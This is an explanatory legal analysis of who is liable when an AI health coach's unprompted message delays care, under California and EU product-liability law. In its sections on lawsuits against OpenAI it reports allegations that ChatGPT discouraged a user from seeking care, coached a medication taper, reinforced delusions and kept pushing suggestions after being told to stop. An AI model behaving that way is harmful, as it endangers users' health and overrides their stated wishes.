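Test results apply to the version tested. Dexcom required users of G7 app version 2.8 and earlier to upgrade by 20 August 2025 because of the missing sensor alert. In April 2026 it notified iPhone users of a different fault in versions 2.9.0 to 2.11.2. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) describes how a minor file check could delay the processing of new glucose readings. Old readings could then flicker across the screen before the current one, and alerts could arrive late. Users who had upgraded as instructed could therefore face another alert problem.

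An LLM's supplier can change the model, so the company may not control the update. The company should fix the model version in its contract where it can, and treat a new model, a revised instruction or a new sensor as a new release. It should first test the new version on its saved cases, including every past incident. It should then run the new version alongside the old one without sending the new version's messages to users, and have clinicians compare the messages that differ. If those look safe, it can move a small share of users to the new version and keep the old one ready to switch back if needed.

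## Working out who is liable under United States law

The decision logs that help a company find a fault become evidence if an injured user sues. American injury law is mostly state law and varies by state. The example below is set in California, where users and families have filed many of the suits against OpenAI.

### A raised pulse and a breathing exercise

Daniel, who is invented, is 46 and pays for an AI health coach. The app reads his pulse from another company's wristband, and an LLM from a third company writes the messages. Two days after a long flight, he sits at his desk for half an hour with a pulse of 108. His usual figure is 66. The coach sends this:

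> You seem stressed. Try five minutes of slow breathing.

Daniel is slightly short of breath and has been wondering whether to call his doctor. The message gives him an explanation, so he does the exercise and goes home early. The next morning he collapses with a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and often causes a fast pulse and breathlessness. He survives with lasting heart damage and misses four months of work.

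### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Daniel has to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused him harm.

Duty is probably the easiest part to establish. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and courts need a clear policy reason to make an exception. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, someone who carelessly gives false information can also be liable for physical harm to a person who reasonably acts on it. The message fits this rule closely because the coach told Daniel that he seemed stressed when the wristband had measured only his pulse.

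Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose the company sends the stress message a million times a year, and one recipient in 100,000 has a dangerous illness and delays care because of it. If the average loss is $500,000, the yearly loss is 10 × $500,000, or $5 million. Adding a line that tells people with chest pain or breathlessness to get urgent care might prevent half of that. If the line costs $200,000 to write and test, and leads 500 healthy people to make clinic visits at $300 each, its total burden is $350,000, compared with a benefit of $2.5 million. A California jury would hear about reasonable care rather than this calculation, but Daniel's lawyer can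 make the same argument in words. The lawyer can also cite published research, such as the study of Dutch students whose watches gave stress scores that were barely related to the stress the students reported.

Causation is much harder to prove because it has two links. Daniel must first show that he would have sought care sooner without the message. His own testimony helps, but the company will reply that many people ignore a fast pulse. A text to his wife at 2 p.m. saying "might call the doctor" would be stronger evidence than his later testimony.

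He must then show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the damage. Suppose that 10 in 100 similar patients suffer lasting heart damage if doctors treat them the same day, and 16 in 100 do if treatment starts the next morning. The delay accounts for 6 of the 16 injuries, or 38 percent. On those figures alone, Daniel loses, because he has to show a probability above 50 percent. If 25 in 100 patients treated the next morning suffered lasting damage, the delay would account for 15 of the 25 injuries, or 60 percent, and he could win.

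Some states soften this rule by letting patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome. In Massachusetts, the first set of figures could support an award of 6 percent of the full damages, because the chance of avoiding injury fell from 90 to 84 percent. But the Massachusetts court limited its rule to medical malpractice, and California courts have refused to adopt a similar rule.

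Daniel can easily prove damage because he has hospital bills, lost wages and a lasting injury. Damage would be harder to prove if the coach had sent a false alarm that kept him awake for a week, because negligence law rarely compensates worry without physical injury. A company therefore faces more legal risk from false reassurance than from needless alarm. This gives it a reason to add "see a doctor" to every message, even though the unnecessary visits can do more harm in total.

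### Undertaking to watch over someone

If the coach had sent nothing, Daniel would have a weaker case. American law generally does not require anyone to warn a stranger about a danger they did not create. The main exception that could help him applies to people who take on a protective task and do it carelessly.

Section 323 of the Restatement covers anyone who undertakes services for another person, free or for payment, that they should recognise as necessary for that person's protection. They are liable for physical harm caused by their lack of reasonable care if it increased the risk of harm, or if the harm resulted from the person's reliance on them. Section 324A extends this liability to harm suffered by third parties. If a hospital hired the coach company to monitor discharged patients, a patient could sue the company even though its contract was with the hospital.

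In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but it ran one and sailors relied on it. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard then had to use due care to keep the light working and, if it went out, to discover the failure and either repair the light or warn that it was out. A heart monitor that stops receiving data without alerting its owner is in much the same position as that lighthouse.

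Daniel will have difficulty proving what the company undertook to do. Courts usually limit the duty to the task the company accepted, and the company will argue that it offered relaxation exercises, not protection from illness. The outcome may depend on its marketing. "We watch your heart so you don't have to" suggests that the company undertook to look for danger, while "Build calmer habits" does not. Even with the second slogan, the company would still be accountable for the message it sent.

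Stating a product's limits clearly in advance can therefore protect both the user and the company, as when Apple tells users that its watch cannot detect heart attacks. The statement is less useful if the product's behavior suggests otherwise. A coach that comments on Daniel's pulse every day leads him to expect a comment when something is wrong.

### Whether the coach is a defective product

Under strict liability, Daniel would not have to prove carelessness, but he would have to show that the coach is a product and that a defect in it injured him.

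Courts have traditionally treated products as physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in the book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products, because pilots use charts like instruments. It also suggested that faulty software might count as a product.

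An alert triggered by a sensor is closer to the chart, because Daniel received a reading of his own body from a device he wore for that purpose, rather than an essay about stress. The company will emphasise the sentence the LLM wrote, which looks more like the book.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on product claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the Character.AI chatbot. She allowed claims based on defects in the app, but not claims based on the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The decision does not bind California courts, but Daniel's lawyer should follow its distinction and base the claim on a defect in the design, which turns a high pulse into a diagnosis of stress without asking about symptoms, rather than on the words "you seem stressed".

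California has two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Daniel can argue that nobody expects a health coach to explain away a warning sign. But courts reserve this test for products that ordinary people understand well enough to judge, and a judge may decide that an AI coach is too complicated.

The second test compares the risks of the design with its benefits. Once Daniel shows that the design caused his injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps Daniel because the company holds the test results. The company would have to explain why the app could not ask "Do you have any other symptoms?" before suggesting a cause.

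Daniel can also claim that the company failed to warn him of a danger it knew or could have known about. A general line in the set-up screen, such as "not a medical device", would be a weak defense. He needed to know at 2:10 p.m. that the wristband could not distinguish stress from illness, and the company could have told him in the message it was already sending.

### What changes because he did not ask

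If Daniel had typed "Why is my heart racing?", the coach would have had to answer or decline. Because he asked nothing, the company could also have chosen to send no message. That option matters most under the risk-benefit test, where a safer alternative is strong evidence of a defect. Sending no message was feasible, would have cost nothing, and would have left in place the worry that was pushing Daniel towards a doctor.

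The company can reasonably reply that a rule treating silence as the safe alternative would also count against every useful alert, including a heart rhythm warning that leads someone to treatment. A court should therefore compare the stress message both with sending nothing and with the best message the company could have sent. Daniel's claim would still be strong, because a message that described his pulse and asked about symptoms would have kept most of the benefit. A company whose careful alert turned out to be wrong should usually win.

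The lack of a request also affects how a jury sees Daniel. A defence lawyer will point out that someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has chosen it over a doctor, but Daniel made no such choice that afternoon. The company chose the moment and the subject, and decided it knew enough to comment. It also invited him to rely on the message by selling a service that promises to notice things he might miss.

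Daniel's case is weaker in one respect because the message was unsolicited. He has to prove that he saw it before he decided to wait, which is harder with a notification that may sit unread on a locked phone than with the answer to a question, which the person who asked almost certainly reads. He can prove it with the company's own records if they show that he opened the message at 2:11 and started the breathing exercise at 2:12.

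### The company's defences

The company will probably first defend itself with its terms of use. Epstein Becker Green notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and state that their consumer products are not for diagnosis or treatment. The firm concludes that users rely on the answers largely at their own risk, with limited legal recourse. This is a fair warning to users, but it overstates how much the terms can protect the company. In California, a manufacturer generally cannot use a disclaimer to escape strict liability for a consumer's physical injury, and a release generally cannot excuse gross negligence.

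A disclaimer can still help the company by showing what it undertook to do and what Daniel could reasonably expect. It helps more if it appears in the message than if he accepted it months earlier with one tap. The terms of use may also require private arbitration, so other users might never learn the result.

The company can argue that Daniel chose to ignore his breathlessness. California reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault but does not bar the claim, so a user who is 30 percent responsible still recovers 70 percent of the damages. A jury might put Daniel's share higher if he had a history of clots and knew the signs, or if the app had asked about symptoms and he had tapped "none".

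Free speech is a more uncertain defence. Judge Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the same issue in litigation over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI from liability. OpenAI also argues, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Lack of foreseeability is a much stronger defence there than in Daniel's case, because a third person's crime came between the chatbot and the victims, whereas it is foreseeable that a user will follow a health coach's advice.

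Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects a forum when a member posts bad medical advice. An LLM's message is different because the company's own system composed it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, but the Court did not decide the question. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. The defence would be stronger if the coach had merely passed on a paragraph from another organisation's website.

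The coach's status as a general wellness product would not settle liability either, because the FDA's decision not to regulate the coach is not a finding that it is safe.

### California's laws on AI autonomy and false credentials

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore cannot use the defence that the LLM invented the diagnosis by itself. The law does not make defendants automatically liable, and they can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person.

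A federal appeals court reached a similar result in another field in August 2026. According to Techdirt, the court ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Identifying that person is harder, as it would be in Daniel's case.

AB 489, also in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using terms or phrases, in advertising or in the system's functionality, that imply a licensed human professional is giving the advice. "You seem stressed" probably does not break this rule. "Your care team has reviewed your heart rate" would be hard to defend if no licensed person had seen it, and so would a message signed "Dr. Maya".

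AB 489 leaves enforcement to California's licensing authorities. Plaintiffs also want to use it in injury suits, through a state rule that presumes carelessness when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. That would shift the burden of proof to the company. It is unsettled whether courts will accept this use of the law.

Other states have their own rules. Utah's H.B. 452 requires chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations to make certain disclosures, and restricts their advertising and use of personal data. Lawyers at McDermott warn in Law360's *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos* that such laws can create consumer protection liability for healthcare companies that use another firm's AI. A hospital that buys an AI coach should therefore read its messages rather than rely on the vendor's assurance that they comply.

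### Scott Winters's suit against OpenAI

The closest real case to Daniel's began on 22 July 2026, when Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before he had a massive pulmonary embolism in July 2025.

Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), gives Winters's account of events. He became dizzy at home on 4 June 2025 and asked ChatGPT about it. Four days later he had a worse spell while preaching, and emergency workers who examined him said he appeared stable. He went home and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder, praised him for resting, and told him he had had far fewer episodes than would make the condition serious. Hours before his collapse, it allegedly described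 tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous".

Winters started these conversations, but he alleges that ChatGPT kept offering more than he asked for. When he asked in February 2025 how to interpret a prostate test, it allegedly asked whether the results were his and whether he wanted help with a treatment plan. Later it allegedly offered dosing schedules and a plan for his next "crash". These offers resemble the unplanned remarks other chatbots have made about rest and mood, though his conversations were already about his health.

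The claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and invasion of privacy. Winters argues that OpenAI had a safer design available because ChatGPT could already refuse certain requests, such as those for copyrighted lyrics. He also brings a claim for negligent undertaking, but only against Altman, whom he accuses of taking over the safety testing of GPT-4o and cutting it short. He does not claim that OpenAI undertook to monitor his health, so a ruling on that claim would give little guidance on the liability of a company that does undertake to monitor a user's health.

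He alleges that his doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement, which supports the claim that the advice to stay in the recliner caused it. He alleges they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If a clot caused his dizziness on 4 June, the illness began before the advice to rest. That would weaken the first claim but strengthen the claim that ChatGPT delayed a diagnosis a doctor could have made in June. OpenAI can point out that emergency workers saw him on 8 June and found him stable.

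The claim under AB 489 has a timing problem because, according to the complaint, the law took effect about six months after the embolism. Winters also relies on California's older ban on practising medicine without a licence. That ban was already in force, but applying it here would require a court to decide that a company can practise medicine through software.

OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Winters wants damages and an order that would halt OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. The company launched Health in ChatGPT the day after he sued, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026). Such an order would also stop the proactive updates that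 the feature can send. The case appears to be at an early stage, and his claims are still allegations.

### Other suits, and how close they come

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a later suit, which alleges that OpenAI violated California law when ChatGPT advised a man on treatment for his mental health. CBS's summary does not mention ChatGPT contacting him first, through a notification or otherwise.

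Two other suits concern medicines and drugs. In May 2026, the parents of a young man named Sam sued over his fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. OpenAI told CBS News that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* lists claims much like Winters's, including one under the law that bars AI from implying it has a medical licence.

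In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death in February. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Hill (2026) also describes the case in *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*. Causation may be easier to prove in this case than in a case about delay, because stopping a prescribed drug is an unusually concrete act.

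Two other suits are closer to involving unsolicited messages. One plaintiff, Chesterton, alleges that she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, and that it kept starting again. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that she had a psychotic break in July 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced her delusions. If she can prove that she asked it to stop, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that she wanted the questions and suggestions. The other suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

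Both complaints concern what a chatbot added to a conversation. As reported, none of these suits is about a message that, like Daniel's, reached someone who was not using the product. There may well be a little-noticed suit over a watch alert or a coaching notification, but Daniel will not find a direct answer to his question in the publicised OpenAI cases.

The California suits against OpenAI may still settle much of the law Daniel needs. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and recommended San Francisco for the proceedings. He also paused the suits until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions but does not decide who is right. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability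 Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs are applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Tech Justice Law expects the Habib case and two others it announced in October to join the group. A decision in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a product would help Daniel considerably, even though most of them are about suicide and delusions.

### Dividing the responsibility

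Several companies and people contributed to Daniel's message, and each will point to the others.

| Party | Why it might be responsible | What would increase its share | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coach company (the deployer) | It chose the trigger and sent the message | Complaints about similar messages; marketing that promises protection | A symptom question before any explanation; a prompt fix after earlier complaints |
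| LLM developer | Its model turned a pulse reading into "you seem stressed" | It advertised the model for health coaching, or knew of this error and did not tell customers | The coach company ignored its instructions or removed a safeguard |
| Wristband maker | It supplied the pulse data | A wrong reading, or a "stress" label attached to the data | An accurate reading with its limits clearly stated |
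| Clinician | They approved the wording or received the alerts | They were treating Daniel and had agreed to review his data | They never saw his data, or the company changed the approved text |
| Daniel | He delayed care despite his symptoms | He dismissed a clear warning or gave false answers | He had mild symptoms and a plausible explanation from a service he paid for |

The coach company is the natural main defendant because it controlled the whole message. The wristband maker is probably not liable, since the pulse reading was right. A supplier of a non-defective component is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it played a substantial part in designing that product. The LLM developer can rely on the same rule if it sold a general model, but less easily if its engineers helped build the coach.

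A doctor who checked message templates for the company and never treated Daniel would be hard to sue for malpractice, because that claim normally requires a doctor-patient relationship. The company would still be liable for the mistakes of a doctor it employed. If a hospital had given Daniel the coach after surgery and told him that nurses would watch his readings, the hospital could owe much more. Surgery raises the risk of clots, and he would have had good reason to think a nurse had seen the number.

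Shares of fault affect who pays as well as how much. Suppose a jury in a negligence case awards $400,000 for bills and lost wages and $600,000 for pain and suffering. It assigns 55 percent of the fault to the coach company, 15 percent to the LLM developer and 30 percent to Daniel, whose own share reduces the total to $700,000. In California, Daniel can collect all of the remaining $280,000 for bills and wages from either company, but each company owes only its own share for pain and suffering, which is $330,000 for the coach company and $90,000 for the developer. If the coach company is bankrupt, Daniel can collect $370,000 from the developer and loses the other $330,000.

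Under strict liability, companies in the same chain of distribution can each owe the full $700,000 for a defective product. A small start-up's customers would therefore have good reason to argue that the LLM developer is part of that chain. The companies can agree in advance that one will reimburse the other, and a deployer should ask for such a promise before launch. The agreement doesn't stop Daniel from suing both companies.

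## Working out who is liable under European Union law

Suppose that Daniel, whose coach told him he seemed stressed the day before his pulmonary embolism, lives in Munich, and that the company released the coach in January 2027. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive, imposes strict liability. It treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, so Daniel would not have to argue about whether software can be a product.

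### Which products and which countries

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The EU fixed this in May with its *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports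 that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late. Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive itself when they sue a private company. A Spanish court would have to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Someone who was still worse off because of the delay might be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state.

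The 1985 rules still govern products released before the new rules apply, but a substantial update can bring an old product under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no test of its own for what is substantial, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Changes that an AI system makes through continuous learning can also count as substantial.

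A sleep app released in 2025 that starts explaining daytime heart rates in 2027 would probably count as a new product, while a bug fix would not make it one. Replacing the LLM with a newer model is harder to classify, so a company should keep the risk assessment for each version.

### Whether the message is a product or just information

The coach company's best opening argument is that the directive's preamble excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

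The coach processed Daniel's own pulse and produced an explanation for him, whereas every reader of that column got the same text. This difference weakens the comparison the company will make between its stress message and the column. The preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". It also states that a digital service can count as a component of a product, and gives the example of a health monitoring service that relies on the product's sensors. A court is therefore more likely to treat the message as faulty software than as bad journalism, although no court has yet ruled on such a message. The company's argument would be much stronger if the coach had only forwarded a general article about stress to all its users.

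### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than Daniel in particular, is entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and what its intended users need. Daniel can argue that people will foreseeably treat a health coach's explanation as a reason not to worry, so a safe coach would ask about symptoms before explaining anything.

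A disclaimer gives the company little protection because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the company improves the coach by adding a symptom question in March, the update does not by itself prove that the January version was defective.

A separate rule requires courts to take into account any failure of a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, to do its job. This could help someone whose heart monitor failed to alert them. In the United States, that person might first have to prove that the company had undertaken to monitor them.

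It is unclear how the rule applies to an alert that misses many cases by design. A smoke alarm that missed six fires in ten would plainly be defective. Apple's blood pressure alert misses about six in ten people with hypertension, but Apple tells users that it will not notify everyone. How a product is presented affects what the public can expect of it, but a warning cannot excuse a defect. The sensible way to reconcile these rules is to compare the alert's performance with what its maker led people to expect.

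### Systems that learn after release

Suppose the coach uses a bandit algorithm that learns from user ratings. In January it often asks about symptoms. By June it rarely does, because users gave higher ratings to simple explanations such as stress.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. A company keeps control as long as it can send updates, so the coach company is responsible for what the bandit algorithm had learned by June. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

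Control also affects the date at which a court judges a product's safety. This is usually the release date, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, it is the moment that control ends. A company that releases a coach in 2027 and still runs it in the cloud in 2029 may therefore have to meet the safety expectations of 2029.

The directive does not require anyone to supply updates. But a manufacturer can't use the later-defect defence if the product became unsafe because it lacked an update the manufacturer could have sent. If a user carelessly ignores an available safety update, a court may reduce the compensation.

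### Damage

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Daniel's heart damage is a personal injury, so he can recover medical costs and lost income. National law determines how much, if anything, he gets for pain and suffering. Countries cannot cap the total.

In Germany, Daniel's health insurer would pay most of his hospital bills and could then claim the money from the coach company. An insurer has the bills of many people who use the same coach, so it might notice a pattern that no single patient could see.

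### Evidence and presumptions

Daniel has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. That could include the decision log, the LLM's instructions and earlier complaints. The company may have to compile new documents to make the evidence understandable. The court can also protect trade secrets.

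This is a larger change in Germany than it would be in California, where parties already exchange much evidence before trial. The company can also request evidence from Daniel, such as his texts about whether to call a doctor.

Five presumptions can then help him. The company may rebut any of them.

| What Daniel shows | What the court presumes | Likely use in his case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | Strong if the company withholds the decision log |
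| The coach broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Possible if the coach was legally a medical device and skipped a required assessment |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | Defect | Weak, because the message looked normal |
| The coach was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Weak until there are similar cases to compare |
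| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | His best chance |

The last presumption could decide the case. In the earlier example, Daniel lost in California if the delay accounted for 38 percent of such injuries and could win if it accounted for 60 percent. German courts ordinarily require the judge to be practically certain, which takes more than a 60 percent probability. Without the presumption, Daniel could therefore lose in Munich even at 60 percent.

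With the presumption, he only has to show that the causal link is likely. The directive gives no percentage, but 60 percent should be enough and 38 percent probably is not. The two courts would then reach the same result on both sets of figures.

The company will reply that a medical expert can assess a delay in treating an embolism without understanding AI, so proof is not excessively difficult. That argument is good for the causal link but poor for the defect, because proving the defect may require explaining why the LLM blamed stress. Daniel doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. The preamble lists machine learning among the factors that can make a case complex. The threshold may also vary by country. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording.

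### Defences and shared liability

The company can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product was not enough to reveal the defect. Its own ignorance is no defence. Siepe and colleagues had already published their results on watch stress scores, so the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether.

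The company can also argue that Daniel was careless in ignoring his breathlessness, which may reduce or eliminate his compensation. Another person's mistake does not reduce what the company owes him. If a doctor misread Daniel's scan the next morning, the company would still owe Daniel the full amount and could try to recover part of it from the doctor. The terms of use cannot limit the claim.

The LLM developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that the coach company built into the product. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the coach's design or the coach company's instructions. If both companies are liable, Daniel can collect the full damages from either one. In the Californian negligence example, the coach company's bankruptcy left him $330,000 short, but here the developer would have to cover the whole sum. He might therefore find it easier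 to collect but still receive less, because German courts usually award far less for pain and suffering than American juries.

The wristband maker supplied an accurate pulse reading and is probably not liable. Making it technically possible for another company's app to connect does not by itself make the maker responsible for the app.

Daniel has three years to sue, starting when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

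### When the manufacturer is outside the EU

If the coach company is in California, it remains liable, but a German judgment may be hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Europe. The directive therefore gives Daniel other possible defendants:

1. He can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.
2. If neither exists, he can sue a fulfilment service provider, meaning a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch.
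3. If he can't identify any of these in the EU, he can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month.

These rules work well for a wristband that is shipped to the buyer, but less well for an app, which nobody warehouses or ships. An app store that acts only as an intermediary is treated like a distributor only if an average consumer would think that the store, or a trader under its control, provides the app. Someone using a coaching app from a small American company could therefore have a good claim but nobody in Europe who has to pay it.

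A company that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as the manufacturer. A German insurer that offers its members an American AI health coach under the insurer's logo takes on a manufacturer's full liability, even if it wrote none of the software. The insurer should get the developer to promise reimbursement and check that the developer could afford to pay.

### Days of worry without an illness

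Marta, also invented, gets an alert on her watch about a possible heart rhythm disorder. She sleeps badly for six nights, misses two days of work and pays €150 for a private ECG. Her heart is healthy, and her doctor does not diagnose an anxiety disorder.

She probably has no claim under the directive, even if the alert was defective. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, which the preamble describes as medically certified damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Six bad nights are unlikely to qualify. The lost pay and the €150 don't give her a claim either, because financial loss alone is not enough.

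The result changes if a psychiatrist diagnoses a panic disorder that began with the alert. Marta could then seek the cost of therapy and her lost income, though the company would look for signs of anxiety in her earlier records. She would also have a claim if a doctor, relying on the alert, ordered an invasive test that injured her.

Marta could also seek compensation for distress under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. But she would have to prove that the company broke the GDPR, for example by analysing her heart data without valid consent, and a false alarm alone would not prove that.

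False alarms usually cause only mild worry, so senders will not owe compensation for most of them. As in the United States, false reassurance carries more legal risk than a false alarm.

### What the directive leaves out

Injured people can still sue under national contract and negligence law. German negligence law is fairly generous to people who bring claims over defective products. Once they prove that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer, the manufacturer generally has to prove that it was not at fault. Manufacturers must also monitor their products for dangers after release, so a company that ignores complaints about a message risks liability under this law too.

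The directive covers products, not the work of doctors and nurses. If a hospital promised that nurses would watch Daniel's readings and they did not, national medical law would govern that failure. In Germany, if an error in treatment is gross, the hospital may have to prove that the error did not cause the harm.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help people with claims based on fault. In certain cases, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. Claimants could also have obtained evidence about high-risk systems. The directive would have added little to Daniel's claim against the coach company. It could have helped him against a careless deployer that was not the manufacturer, such as a hospital that used the coach contrary to its instructions for use. It would not have helped Marta, because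 it would have left national rules on which harms can be compensated unchanged.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Socialist and Green members want new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate that act, points out that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. The act does leave that gap, but the product directive fills most of it for health messages.

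### Whether the presumptions go too far

Supporters argue that the presumptions correct an imbalance of information. The coach company knows how it built the product and what users complained about, while Daniel knows only what appeared on his phone. Even if he had the logs, he would need an expert to interpret them. The company can rebut any presumption and usually has the best evidence for doing so.

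German business groups fear that the new rules favour claimants too much. The industry federation BDI (2026) warns of legal uncertainty and abusive claims, and wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly. The chamber of commerce, DIHK, objects to the disclosure rules on grounds of procedural fairness in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and predicts more litigation in *Product liability extended*. These objections are general, but they suggest a worry that companies may withdraw useful health warnings to avoid being sued.

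If Apple's blood pressure alert misses people who then have strokes, they could argue that the alert failed in its purpose. Apple would have faced none of those claims if it had never offered the feature, but then nobody would have benefited from it.

The worry is less convincing for false alarms, since people like Marta can rarely claim. If anything, the directive encourages companies that already offer alerts to send more of them. The greater danger is that companies will drop alerts and sell only lifestyle tips, which nobody would compare to a smoke alarm. Courts could prevent most of this by holding an alert to the detection rate its maker published. A company that announced a modest rate and achieved it would then be fairly safe from liability, but one that promised "peace of mind" would not. The Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits, and on the availability of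 insurance, by 9 December 2030.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European product liability directive. The act covers goods and electricity. Software inside a watch is part of the watch, but whether a downloaded coaching app counts as goods is uncertain.

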